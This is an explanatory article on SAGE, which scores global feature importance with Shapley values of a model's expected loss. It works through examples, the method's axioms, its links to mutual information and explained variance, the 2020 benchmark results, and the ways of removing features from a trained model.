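# Global Shapley feature importance based on expected loss, and how missing features are handled

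## Predictions, expected loss and the Shapley value

Global feature importance techniques measure how much a trained prediction model relies on each input variable across a whole dataset. One family divides the model's accuracy among the inputs using the Shapley value, a rule the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of joint work. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) proposed the best-known member of this family, SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*.

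Applying the rule requires measuring the model's accuracy with some inputs missing. Most trained models cannot run that way, so analysts have to simulate the absence. When inputs are correlated, the two main ways of doing this generally produce different scores for the same model on the same data. Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from this step.

### Prediction and loss

A prediction model is a function $f$ that takes the values of $d$ features (also called inputs), $X = (X_1, \dots, X_d)$, and returns a prediction of a target $Y$. For example, a clinic might have a model that predicts systolic blood pressure from a patient's height, weight and age. Everything below assumes that the model has already been trained, so $f$ is fixed.

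A loss function $\ell$ turns a prediction and the true outcome into a penalty. For numerical targets the usual choice is squared error, the square of the difference between the two. If the model predicts 128 and the nurse measures 125, the loss is $3^2 = 9$. When the target is a category, such as whether the patient has hypertension, the model typically returns probabilities, and the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true category. If that probability is 0.8, the loss is $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$. If it is 0.1, the loss is about 2.30, so cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

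The expected loss is the average penalty over the whole population from which the data come:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big].$$

Statisticians also call the expected loss the population risk. Nobody observes the whole population, so analysts estimate it by averaging the loss over patients whom the model did not see in training. Four such patients with errors of 3, −1, 1 and 5 have squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 25, and the estimate is 36/4 = 9. Any importance score that comes from dividing up an expected loss is in the units of that loss, so a score of 3.5 means 3.5 units of squared error (or of cross-entropy), not 3.5 per cent.

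### One prediction or the whole dataset

A local explanation concerns a single prediction, such as why the model returned 150 for one patient, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all patients. The two usually explain different quantities as well. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) describes a local explanation as an attempt to mimic the prediction with only some of the features present, and a global one as usually tracking a measure of performance, such as the share of variation that the model explains. Unlike explaining a prediction, explaining a loss requires the true outcome.

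"Global" importance can also mean a summary of local scores. SHAP is a popular method that applies the Shapley value to single predictions, but its users often want one ranking for the whole dataset. According to *$\phi$-Table* (2025), they commonly get it by averaging the absolute values of the local scores. That average measures how far a feature moves predictions, whether or not it moves them towards the truth.

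The two kinds of score can differ widely. Suppose the blood-pressure model has a bug that adds 5 to the prediction when a coin lands heads and subtracts 5 when it lands tails. The coin moves every prediction by 5, so its average absolute score is 5, and it may well rank above age. But the coin is unrelated to blood pressure, so including it raises the expected squared error by 25, and its score based on reductions in loss is −25. From here on, "global" means loss-based.

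### Dividing a joint gain

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every group of players. Each group $S$ is called a coalition, and $v(S)$ is its worth. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. The company knows the profit for every possible group of employees and must decide how much to pay each one.

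For a prediction model, the players are the features, a coalition is the set of features available to the model, and the worth is the loss that those features avoid. Take a model with two features, A and B. Its expected loss is 10 with no features available, 6 with A alone, 7 with B alone and 4 with both. (How a model can run on A alone is the difficulty that comes last in this section.) The gains over having no features are then

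$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \quad v(\{A\}) = 4, \quad v(\{B\}) = 3, \quad v(\{A,B\}) = 6.$$

There are 6 units of improvement to divide between A and B. One way to score a feature is by how much the loss rises when it is removed from the full model. Without A the loss rises from 4 to 7, so A scores 3. Without B it rises from 4 to 6, so B scores 2, and the total is only 5. Scoring each feature by how much it reduces the loss on its own gives 4 + 3 = 7. Both totals are off by one because A and B partly duplicate each other. The removal scores leave out the shared unit, because the remaining feature still supplies it, while the solo scores count it twice.

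The discrepancy here is one unit out of six, but it has no fixed limit. Covert and colleagues point out that two perfectly correlated features, each highly predictive, would both look unimportant if an analyst removed them one at a time and retrained the model each time. The opposite failure occurs when features are useful only together. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides, give the extreme case, in which the full set of players earns 1 and every smaller coalition earns nothing. Removing any one player therefore loses the whole 1, so with ten players the removal scores sum to 10.

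Shapley's solution is to let the players arrive one by one. Each player receives what they add on arrival, and the value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, presents it in this form, with every order equally likely. Two features have two orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
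| A, then B | 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 |
| B, then A | 6 − 3 = 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |

So A gets 3.5 and B gets 2.5. These add up to the worth of the full coalition minus the worth of the empty one, because the contributions in each row add up to that difference, whatever the order.

In general there are $d!$ orders of $d$ players. Write $P_i^\pi$ for the set of players who arrive before player $i$ in order $\pi$. The Shapley value of $i$ is

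$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[ v\big(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i^\pi\big) \Big].$$

The term in brackets is the player's contribution to the coalition already present. (Game theorists say "marginal contribution", but "marginal" has a different meaning in probability, and that meaning matters below.)

Many orders put the same players ahead of $i$, in a different sequence, and all of those orders yield the same contribution. Grouping them gives a second formula, which runs over coalitions instead of orders. With $D$ for the full set of players and $|S|$ for the number of players in $S$,

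$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \Big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \Big].$$

The weight is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$ in a random ordering of the $d$ players. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the members of $S$ can arrive before $i$ in $|S|!$ orders, and the remaining players can follow in $(d - |S| - 1)!$ orders. Multiplying these counts and dividing by $d!$ gives the probability.

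*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the weights with a voting example. A parliament of 100 has two parties with 49 seats each and a third with 2, and a simple majority passes a bill. A coalition is worth 1 if it can pass the bill and 0 otherwise. The small party can join four possible coalitions, counting the empty one. Joining the empty coalition has weight 1/3 and adds 0. Joining either large party alone has weight 1/6 and adds 1, since 49 + 2 makes a majority. Joining both large parties has weight 1/3 and adds 0, because they already have the votes. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. The large parties also get 1/3 each, since any two parties can pass a bill and no party can do so alone.

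### Why this rule and not another

Averaging over orders is one of several reasonable rules. The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Serrano (2007) sets out in *Cooperative Games*. Efficiency requires the payments to add up to the worth of the full set of players. Symmetry requires two players who add the same amount to every coalition to receive the same payment. The dummy condition requires a player who adds nothing to any coalition to receive nothing. Additivity requires each player's payment in the sum of two games to equal the sum of that player's payments in each. Machine-learning papers usually state additivity as linearity, which also covers games multiplied by a constant.

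Sarpong and Commey sketch a proof that only one rule satisfies the axioms. It starts with simple games, in which a coalition earns 1 if it contains everyone in some fixed group and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group are dummies and get nothing. Players inside it are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they split the 1 equally. Every game with $v(\varnothing) = 0$ is a weighted sum of such simple games, in exactly one way, so linearity determines every payment. The two-feature game above is 4 times the simple game for A alone, plus 3 times the one for B alone, minus 1 times the one for A and B together. The 1 subtracted for their overlap is split equally, so A gets 4 − ½ = 3.5 and B gets 3 − ½ = 2.5.

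All four conditions are necessary in this form. Beechey and colleagues remark that the dummy condition follows from the other three, but splitting the total equally among all players satisfies those three and still gives a useless player a share. The remark would hold for Shapley's original axioms. There were only three of these, according to the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, because Shapley's efficiency axiom was stronger. It required that whenever a group of players accounts for the whole worth of every coalition, the shares within that group add up to the group's worth, which already leaves a useless player with nothing.

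Of these conditions, additivity is the weakest as a principle of fairness. Serrano describes it as a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple. But the Shapley value can be derived without it. In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young replaced additivity and the dummy condition with the requirement that a player's payment depend only on that player's own contributions. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this requirement leads to the same formula.

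Because the Shapley value is linear and expected loss is an average over individual cases, a feature's global score equals the average of its Shapley values in separate games for each case, where the payoff is the loss on that case alone. The global score can therefore be computed by averaging these local values, which are signed effects on the loss. The SHAP average described earlier uses absolute effects on the prediction instead.

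The Shapley value does not require the assumption, common in economics, that separate coalitions never lose by merging. Features A and B violate it because they are worth 4 and 3 separately but only 6 together. Overlapping features will often violate it too.

The uniqueness result takes $v$ as given. The four conditions determine how to divide the worths of the coalitions, but not how to define those worths. In the parliament, the seat counts fix each coalition's worth, but for a prediction model someone has to choose how to define it.

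### A model needs a value for every input

Machine learning models "are not coalitional games by default", as Chen and colleagues write. A company can open with half its staff, but the blood-pressure model needs values for height, weight and age, and returns no number if weight is missing. Entering zero does not help much, because the model then treats the patient as weighing 0 kg. Retraining without weight produces a number, but that number describes a different model. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) reviewed 26 explanation methods that depend on withholding features and found more than ten ways of doing so.

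The most common conventions replace the missing weight with many plausible values, one at a time, and average the resulting predictions. These values may be plausible for anyone in the population or for someone of this patient's height. Explaining the difference requires three concepts from probability, which we can define using a table of 100 imaginary adults.

| | Light | Heavy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
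| Short | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Tall | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Height and weight are correlated in this table, meaning that they tend to rise and fall together. The correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. With short and light coded as 0, and tall and heavy as 1, it is 0.6.

The marginal distribution of weight is the distribution in the population as a whole, with height ignored: 50 per cent light and 50 per cent heavy. Its name comes from the totals in the margin of the table. The conditional distribution of weight given height uses only the people of that height. Among the tall it is 20 per cent light and 80 per cent heavy, and among the short it is the reverse. If each of the four cells held 25 people, height and weight would be independent, and the conditional distribution would equal the marginal one at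 every height. (Zero correlation alone does not guarantee this, since two quantities can depend on each other along a curve.)

When several features are missing, such as weight and waist size, their joint marginal distribution keeps the relation between them, so heavy people still tend to have large waists. It leaves out only their relation to the features that are still known, such as height.

Suppose the model predicts 140 for tall, heavy people and 120 for tall, light people, and the analyst withholds a tall patient's weight. Averaging over the marginal distribution of weight gives 0.5 × 140 + 0.5 × 120 = 130. Averaging over its conditional distribution, given that the patient is tall, gives 0.8 × 140 + 0.2 × 120 = 136. The 6-point difference comes entirely from the choice of distribution.

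## Sharing out a model's predictive power: the SAGE value

Both ways of withholding a feature produce an average prediction, and the definition of a SAGE value requires only that average. For a coalition $S$, let $X_S$ be the values of its features, and let the restricted model $f_S(X_S)$ be the model's average prediction given those values. With no features known, $f_S$ is a constant, the average prediction over the whole population, and with every feature known it is the model itself. For any other coalition, $f_S$ depends on the removal rule. The examples in this section use conditional removal, as Covert and colleagues do in their definition.

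### From average predictions to scores

The predictive power of a coalition is the expected loss that the model avoids by knowing its features:

$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big].$$

The SAGE value of feature $i$ is its Shapley value in the game with these worths. The baseline loss cancels whenever one worth is subtracted from another, which leaves

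$$\phi_i(v_f) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!} \Big[ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_{S \cup \{i\}}(X_{S \cup \{i\}}), Y)\big] \Big].$$

In words, it is the average drop in expected loss when the feature becomes known.

Suppose that among the 100 imaginary adults from the previous section, average blood pressure is 110 for the 40 short, light people, 130 for the 10 short, heavy ones, 120 for the 10 tall, light ones and 140 for the 40 tall, heavy ones. The model predicts exactly these averages, and individual blood pressures vary around them with a variance of 100.

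| Features known | Predictions | Expected squared error | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 285 | 0 |
| Height | 114 or 136 | 164 | 121 |
| Weight | 112 or 138 | 116 | 169 |
| Both | 110, 120, 130 or 140 | 100 | 185 |

Height lowers the loss by 121 if it comes first and by 185 − 169 = 16 if it comes after weight, so its SAGE value is the average, 68.5. Weight lowers the loss by 169 if it comes first and by 185 − 121 = 64 if it comes after height, which averages to 116.5. The two values add up to 185. The remaining loss of 100 comes from variation that neither feature can predict, so it isn't assigned to either of them.

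The baseline is the model's own average prediction, which need not be the best constant guess. Under squared error, if the model added 10 to every prediction, all four losses in the table would rise by 100 and both scores would stay the same. SAGE values therefore cannot show that a model is wrong by a constant amount. They also do not depend on a feature's units. Covert and colleagues note that a model gets the same scores whether it receives gene counts or their logarithms, as long as it converts one into the other before predicting.

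### One fixed model, or the best model for each coalition

The function $v_f$ describes one trained model. Covert and colleagues also define a universal predictive power, which describes the data:

$$v(S) = \min_{c}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(c, Y)\big] - \min_{g}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(X_S), Y)\big].$$

The first minimum is over constant predictions and the second is over all functions of the features in $S$. The universal version therefore uses a different optimal model for each coalition, while $v_f$ uses a single model trained on all the features and averages its predictions over the missing ones.

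The choice between $v_f$ and $v$ depends on the analyst's purpose. A bank that is checking a credit model already in use needs $v_f$, because it is partly looking for the model's mistakes. A biologist who asks which genes carry information about a disease needs $v$, because the trained model only approximates the unknown relationship. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) share the biologist's aim in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*. They want importance to be defined for the best possible predictor, and they treat the fitted model's errors as an estimation problem.

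The two versions coincide when the model is optimal and the loss is of a suitable kind. Under squared error the optimal model is the conditional mean, $f(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$. Averaging it over the missing features, given the known ones, yields

$$f_S(X_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] \,\big|\, X_S\big] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S],$$

and this is the best prediction anyone could make from $X_S$ alone. In the example, the predictions of 114 and 136 are the true average pressures of short and tall people, so a new model trained on height could do no better. The same argument works for cross-entropy when the model returns the true class probabilities. Covert and colleagues extend it to all strictly proper scoring rules, which are losses that a forecaster can minimize only by reporting the true probabilities.

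It fails for some common losses, including absolute error, whose optimal prediction is a median. Suppose that half of all patients have $X = 0$ and an outcome of 0, while the other half have $X = 1$ and an outcome of 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The optimal model predicts 0 for the first half and 10 for the second, with an expected error of 2. Its average prediction is 5, which is off by 5 for every patient, so the value of $X$ under $v_f$ is $5 - 2 = 3$. But the best constant prediction is 0, with an expected error of 3, so the universal predictive power of $X$ is $3 - 2 = 1$.

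Real models are not optimal, and it is useful to know which way their errors push the scores. With squared error and conditional removal, a little algebra gives

$$v_f(S) = v(S) - \operatorname{Var}\big(f_S(X_S) - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]\big).$$

The last term is the variance of the gap between the restricted model and the best prediction from the same features. Adding features never reduces this variance, because the gap for a smaller coalition is an average of the gaps for a larger one, and averaging never increases variance. Under these conditions, a feature's SAGE value is therefore never higher for an imperfect model than for the optimal model, and it can be much lower.

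For other losses, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, trace the discrepancy to excess loss, the amount by which a restricted model's expected loss exceeds that of its optimal counterpart. The error in a feature's score is the excess loss without the feature minus the excess loss with it, averaged over coalitions with the Shapley weights, plus a sampling error from the finite test set. (Their printed formula for SAGE reverses the two terms, apparently by mistake.) Analysts who train several models to get more stable scores can reduce the excess loss by averaging the models' predictions and then scoring the combined model. Averaging the models' separate scores leaves each model's excess loss in place. In simulations with 20 features, averaging the predictions first gave more accurate SAGE values for both random forests and neural networks.

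### What an optimal model's scores measure

For an optimal model under conditional removal, the contributions turn into quantities that statisticians and information theorists already use. Take cross-entropy first. If the model returns the true probabilities $p(Y \mid X)$, the restricted model returns $p(Y \mid X_S)$, and its expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p(Y \mid X_S)\big] = H(Y \mid X_S).$$

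This is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X_S$ is known. With no features known, the loss is the full entropy $H(Y)$. The predictive power is the difference between them,

$$v(S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_S) = I(Y; X_S),$$

which is the mutual information between the target and the coalition. A feature's contribution to $S$ is then $H(Y \mid X_S) - H(Y \mid X_S, X_i)$, or $I(Y; X_i \mid X_S)$, the conditional mutual information. It measures how much the feature reveals about the target beyond what $S$ has already revealed.

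The SAGE value averages this quantity over coalitions, so features that contribute in different ways can have the same value. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent coin tosses, and $Y$ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Either coin alone gives no information about $Y$, but the two together determine it. Each feature therefore contributes 0 when added first and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when added second, which gives it a SAGE value of about 0.35. Now suppose $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$ are all copies of a single coin toss. Each feature contributes 0.69 when added first and 0 when added second, so its SAGE value is again about 0.35. A model needs both features in the first case, but in the second it could drop either one without predicting any worse.

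Under squared error, entropy gives way to variance. The loss of the optimal restricted model is $\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X_S)]$, the average variance left within groups of people who share the same $X_S$. Since total variance is the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between them,

$$v(S) = \operatorname{Var}(Y) - \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X_S)\big] = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]\big).$$

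The contribution of feature $i$ is the extra variance that it explains:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S, X_i] \,\big|\, X_S\big)\Big].$$

In the blood-pressure example, the optimal prediction for short people is 110 with probability 0.8 and 130 with probability 0.2, depending on their weight, so its variance is 64. The variance among tall people is also 64, which matches the contribution of weight once height is known. Dividing every score by the variance of $Y$ turns it into a share of $R^2$, the proportion of variance explained. Here $R^2$ is 185/285, or about 65 per cent, with weight contributing 41 percentage points and height 24.

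Neither conditional mutual information nor explained variance can be negative, so an optimal model has no negative SAGE values.

### Scoring the loss or scoring the prediction

Because a SAGE value is an average over cases, it has a local counterpart. For one patient with features $x$ and outcome $y$, the game is

$$v_{f,x,y}(S) = \ell(f_\varnothing, y) - \ell(f_S(x_S), y).$$

Suppose the model predicts 140 for a tall, heavy patient. Ordinary SHAP values explain why this is 15 points above the average prediction of 125, assigning 6.5 to height and 8.5 to weight. These values don't depend on the patient's true blood pressure, but the Shapley values of the loss do. If the true pressure is 150, height scores 236.5 and weight 288.5, because both moved the prediction towards the truth. If it is 130, the average prediction would have been closer than the model's, and the scores are −23.5 and −51.5.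 Averaging these loss-based scores over all patients gives back 68.5 for height and 116.5 for weight.

Loss-based local scores are older than SAGE. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) used them to monitor a model of how long hospital procedures take, trained on one year of data and run on the following three. The researchers deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through. The error was not visible in the model's overall loss, but a plot of the loss attributed to one of those rooms clearly showed when it began. Covert and colleagues noted in their 2020 paper that this earlier work had not analysed the global average in depth, and that calculating it one case at a time takes a lot of computation.

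The more common global summary, the mean absolute SHAP value, never uses $Y$. How much this matters is easiest to see in a linear model. Johnsen, Strümke and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring feature importance with uncertainties in high-dimensional data*, show that with independent features and squared error, a feature with fitted coefficient $\hat\beta$ makes the same contribution to every coalition, so that this is also its SAGE value:

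$$2\hat\beta \operatorname{Cov}(Y, X_k) - \hat\beta^2 \operatorname{Var}(X_k).$$

The first term is positive if the model has the direction of the relationship right. The second is always a cost, since any feature the model uses makes its predictions more variable. Take a feature that equals 1 or −1 equally often and whose correct coefficient is 3:

| Fitted coefficient | Mean absolute SHAP | SAGE value |
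|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | −16 |

The SHAP summary keeps rising with the coefficient, while the SAGE value peaks at the correct coefficient, falls to zero at twice that size and then turns negative. For a feature that is pure noise, the correct coefficient is 0, so any other value makes the score negative. This happened with the coin-toss bug in the previous section, where a coefficient of 5 gave a score of −25.

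The textbook chapter *Feature Importance* gives an example of a model fitting noise this way. A support vector machine (a flexible type of prediction model) learned from 200 cases with 50 features unrelated to the outcome. Its mean absolute error was 0.29 on the training data and 0.82 on new data, compared with 0.78 for always predicting the mean. If its average prediction was close to the mean outcome, its 50 SAGE values on new data would sum to about −0.04. The features' mean absolute SHAP values would be positive, because the features did affect the predictions.

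The loss must be measured on new data. On the training data, a coefficient fitted to noise agrees with that noise, so the feature seems to reduce the loss and its SAGE value is also positive. Johnsen and colleagues therefore insist on data that the model was not fitted to. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) similarly criticizes economic forecasting, where most applications compute SHAP values on the sample used for fitting. It proposes refitting the model at each date and explaining the forecast for the next period. That is an improvement, but a Shapley value of a forecast still does not depend on how accurate the forecast was.

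In *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy*, Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2022) compared both kinds of score on forecasts of US inflation. They found important discrepancies between how much predictors mattered to the predictions in the fitting sample and how much they contributed to the loss on new data. Their simulations explored possible sources of these discrepancies, including overfitting, structural breaks in the economy and changes in the predictors' volatility.

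### What a negative score means

A negative SAGE value means that giving the model the feature raises its expected loss, averaged over the orders in which features can be added. The value describes how this model uses the feature, so even an informative feature can have a negative value. In the last row of the table above, the feature scores −16, but it would score 9 in a model with the right coefficient. Retraining the model may therefore be better than deleting the feature.

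The hospital model had a real case of this. Knowing whether a patient had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, lowered the model's loss during training and early in the deployment period. The benefit then faded, and by the end the feature was making predictions worse. The investigators traced the drift to changes in technology and staffing that had altered how long the relevant heart procedure takes. The feature still described the patients correctly, but the relationship the model had learned was out of date. (In a small test set, a slightly negative score may also be nothing more than sampling error.)

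### Forerunners in regression and sensitivity analysis

Statisticians were dividing up $R^2$ by averaging over orderings of the predictors long before the idea was used in machine learning. According to Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold first proposed the method in 1980. They added the predictors to a linear regression one at a time, recorded the rise in explained variance at each step and averaged over all orders. Grömping suggests that the method was adopted slowly because it required a lot of computing and its original justification was ad hoc. Several fields reinvented it under other names, including hierarchical partitioning and dominance analysis. Stufken pointed out its equivalence with the Shapley value in 1992, and Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game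 theory approach*, derived the same formula from game theory to rank strongly correlated predictors.

Covert and colleagues call this method Shapley net effects. It fits a separate linear regression for every coalition, so it estimates universal predictive power restricted to linear models. With 20 predictors, it requires about a million regressions. SAGE avoids the refitting by reusing one model, and it works with any kind of model and loss.

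A second line of work comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertain inputs affect the output of a function such as an engineering simulation. The payoff is $\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S])$, the output variance that a coalition explains, and the resulting scores are called Shapley effects. Owen proposed the approach in 2014, and Song and colleagues advocated it for dependent inputs in 2016. In *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, Owen and Prieur (2016) argue for it over an older technique that extends the analysis of variance to dependent inputs. The older technique is not available even for correlated, normally distributed inputs, and it can give an input negative importance. They object that an input the function uses could then rank below one it never uses, which has zero importance. Shapley effects are never negative, because knowing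 more inputs never reduces the explained variance.

Shapley effects are the special case of SAGE in which the target is the model's own output, $Y = f(X)$, and the loss is squared error. The supplement to the 2020 SAGE paper shows that with any other target, the two generally agree only if the loss is squared error and the model is the conditional mean. In the coin-toss bug, the coin accounts for 25 units of variance in the predictions, so its Shapley effect is 25, but its SAGE value is −25. Owen and Prieur's objection to negative scores does not carry over to SAGE, because it concerns simulations, which have no separate true value that an input could move the output away from.

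### The 2020 experiments

Shapley's axioms specify how to divide a total, but they don't guarantee that the resulting scores are a useful summary. Covert and colleagues approached this by treating the sum of the SAGE values of the features in a coalition as an estimate of the coalition's predictive power. The estimate is exact for the empty and full coalitions, and for the others it is the best additive fit in a weighted least-squares sense. It can still be far off. In the blood-pressure example, height alone has a predictive power of 121 but a SAGE value of 68.5.

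They tested the approximation on five datasets: bank marketing (16 features), bicycle rental demand (12), credit quality (20), breast cancer subtypes (50 genes) and MNIST handwritten digits (784 pixels). For each dataset they drew random subsets of features, 5,000 for most and 1,500 for MNIST, and trained a new model on each subset. They measured the correlation between the subsets' summed scores and their models' performance. The competing scores came from shuffling one feature at a time (permutation), replacing it with its mean, retraining without it (ablation) and training a model on it alone (univariate).

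| Dataset | SAGE | Permutation | Mean replacement | Ablation | Univariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.9937 | 0.9918 | – | 0.9779 | 0.9666 |
| Bicycles | 0.9815 | 0.9798 | 0.9798 | 0.9651 | 0.9587 |
| Credit | 0.9565 | 0.9571 | – | 0.2621 | 0.9542 |
| Breast cancer | 0.8611 | 0.8581 | 0.8490 | −0.0371 | 0.8718 |
| MNIST | 0.4868 | 0.4855 | 0.4824 | −0.4536 | 0.4865 |

SAGE came first on three datasets, including MNIST, where it led by 0.0003. It narrowly lost to permutation on credit quality and to univariate models on breast cancer. Ablation was the only method that did clearly badly, and only on datasets with many features or little data. Its scores on MNIST were close to meaningless because the other pixels make up for any one that is missing.

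The high correlations are partly an effect of subset size. The researchers drew the size of each subset uniformly at random, and larger subsets tend to have both higher summed scores and better models, whichever method supplies the scores. Part of the correlation would therefore arise even if a method could not tell good features from bad. The test also used retrained models, so it measures how well the scores track universal predictive power more than how well they describe the original model. On MNIST, no method's correlation exceeded 0.49, which suggests that a sum of individual scores predicts a subset's performance poorly when hundreds of pixels carry overlapping information.

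A second MNIST test ranked the pixels with each method and retrained models on only the top or bottom of each ranking. SAGE was best at finding pixels that support an accurate model, and univariate scores were best at finding useless ones.

In the last experiment, the researchers made three damaged copies of the bank marketing test set. One shifted the month by one, and the other two gave the length of phone calls in seconds and in hours instead of minutes. The model was less accurate on all three. When the month was shifted, its SAGE value was much lower than on the intact validation data, and the values for call length also revealed the change of units. The conditions were favourable because each copy had a single known fault and there was an intact dataset for comparison. A lower SAGE value alone isn't enough to tell a coding error from a real change in the world, like the one that affected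 the hospital model.

Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional removal, but in all of these runs their sampling algorithm drew the missing features from the marginal distribution, using 512 background cases for the bank, bicycle and credit data. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023) point out in *iSAGE* that this amounts to assuming independent features, which is rarely realistic. The table therefore gives estimates of marginal scores, for which the identities linking SAGE to mutual information and explained variance do not generally hold.

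## Ways to withhold a feature from a trained model

Covert and colleagues defined SAGE with conditional removal but ran it with a different removal rule. This substitution is common because conditional removal is much harder to carry out, but it changes the scores. For a linear model with two correlated inputs, a few lines of algebra give the exact size of the change.

### Five removal rules

A removal rule turns a model that needs all $d$ features into a restricted model $f_S$ that needs only the features in $S$, where $\bar S$ denotes the missing features. The table shows five common rules applied to the blood-pressure model, which predicts 140 for tall, heavy patients and 120 for tall, light ones. The patient is tall, and the analyst withholds their weight.

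| Rule | Prediction from the known values $x_S$ | Tall patient |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | 136 |
| Marginal | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ | 130 |
| Product of marginals | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, with each missing feature drawn separately | 130 |
| Fixed baseline | $f(x_S, c_{\bar S})$ for chosen values $c$ | 120 (light) or 140 (heavy) |
| Refitting | $g_S(x_S)$, a new model trained on $S$ alone | 136 |

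Conditional removal requires the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, for every coalition. In the imaginary population of 100 adults, this only means counting how many of the tall people are heavy. But if the clinic records height in millimetres, few patients have exactly the same height, and the analyst has to model the distribution instead. In return, the trained model receives only combinations of values that can occur in the real data, provided the estimated distribution is accurate.

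Marginal removal needs only a sample of rows. The analyst keeps the patient's height, copies the missing values from randomly chosen people and averages the predictions. The copied values are unrelated to the patient's height, so some of the resulting patients may be unlike anyone in the population. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, plot 100 points from two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, then shuffle one of the features. Many of the shuffled points land far outside the original cloud. Before shuffling, two such features differ by more than three times the standard deviation of their difference in about 0.3 per cent of pairs. After shuffling, about a third of pairs exceed the same threshold. The main objection to marginal removal is that training gives a model little guidance on such off-support inputs.

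Drawing from the product of single-feature marginals also ignores how the missing features depend on each other. Suppose a model adds 10 to its prediction for people who are both heavy and large-waisted, and half the population is both while the other half is neither. Copying weight and waist together from randomly chosen people gives an average addition of 5. Drawing them separately gives 2.5, and half of the resulting combinations don't exist in the population. One advantage is that the analyst needs only each feature's own distribution. Covert and colleagues list Quantitative Input Influence, an earlier Shapley-based approach, as the main method that uses this rule.

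Replacing a feature with a fixed baseline takes the least computation, because it needs only one value per feature and one prediction. Methods for images often use zeros or grey pixels, and the mean is a natural choice for tables. The baseline can easily fall outside the support of the data. If light is coded as 0 and heavy as 1, the mean weight is 0.5, which no person has. For a tall person of weight 0.5, a linear model returns 130, but a decision tree returns either 120 or 140, depending on which side of its split 0.5 falls.

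The choice of baseline also affects the scores. Suppose the model $f = 2X_1$ is optimal under squared error, where $X_1$ has mean 0 and variance 1. With a baseline of 0, including $X_1$ reduces the expected loss by 4. With a baseline of 1, it reduces the loss by 8, only because the model's prediction without $X_1$ is worse.

Refitting requires the original training data, the outcomes and a training run for every coalition. Each new model takes only the features it was trained on, so it never receives an off-support input. But the scores then don't describe the one model that the clinic uses. The ablation scores in the 2020 experiments came from refitting without one feature at a time, a method also called leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO).

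Several of these rules are equivalent in some cases. Conditional removal, marginal removal and the product of marginals are the same when all features are independent. For a linear model, replacing missing features with their means gives the same predictions as marginal removal, even if the features are correlated. Refitting matches conditional removal when the models are optimal and the loss is suitable, as described earlier. This is why 136 appears twice in the table. Covert and colleagues therefore treat most of the alternatives as approximations to conditional removal, each with its own assumptions.

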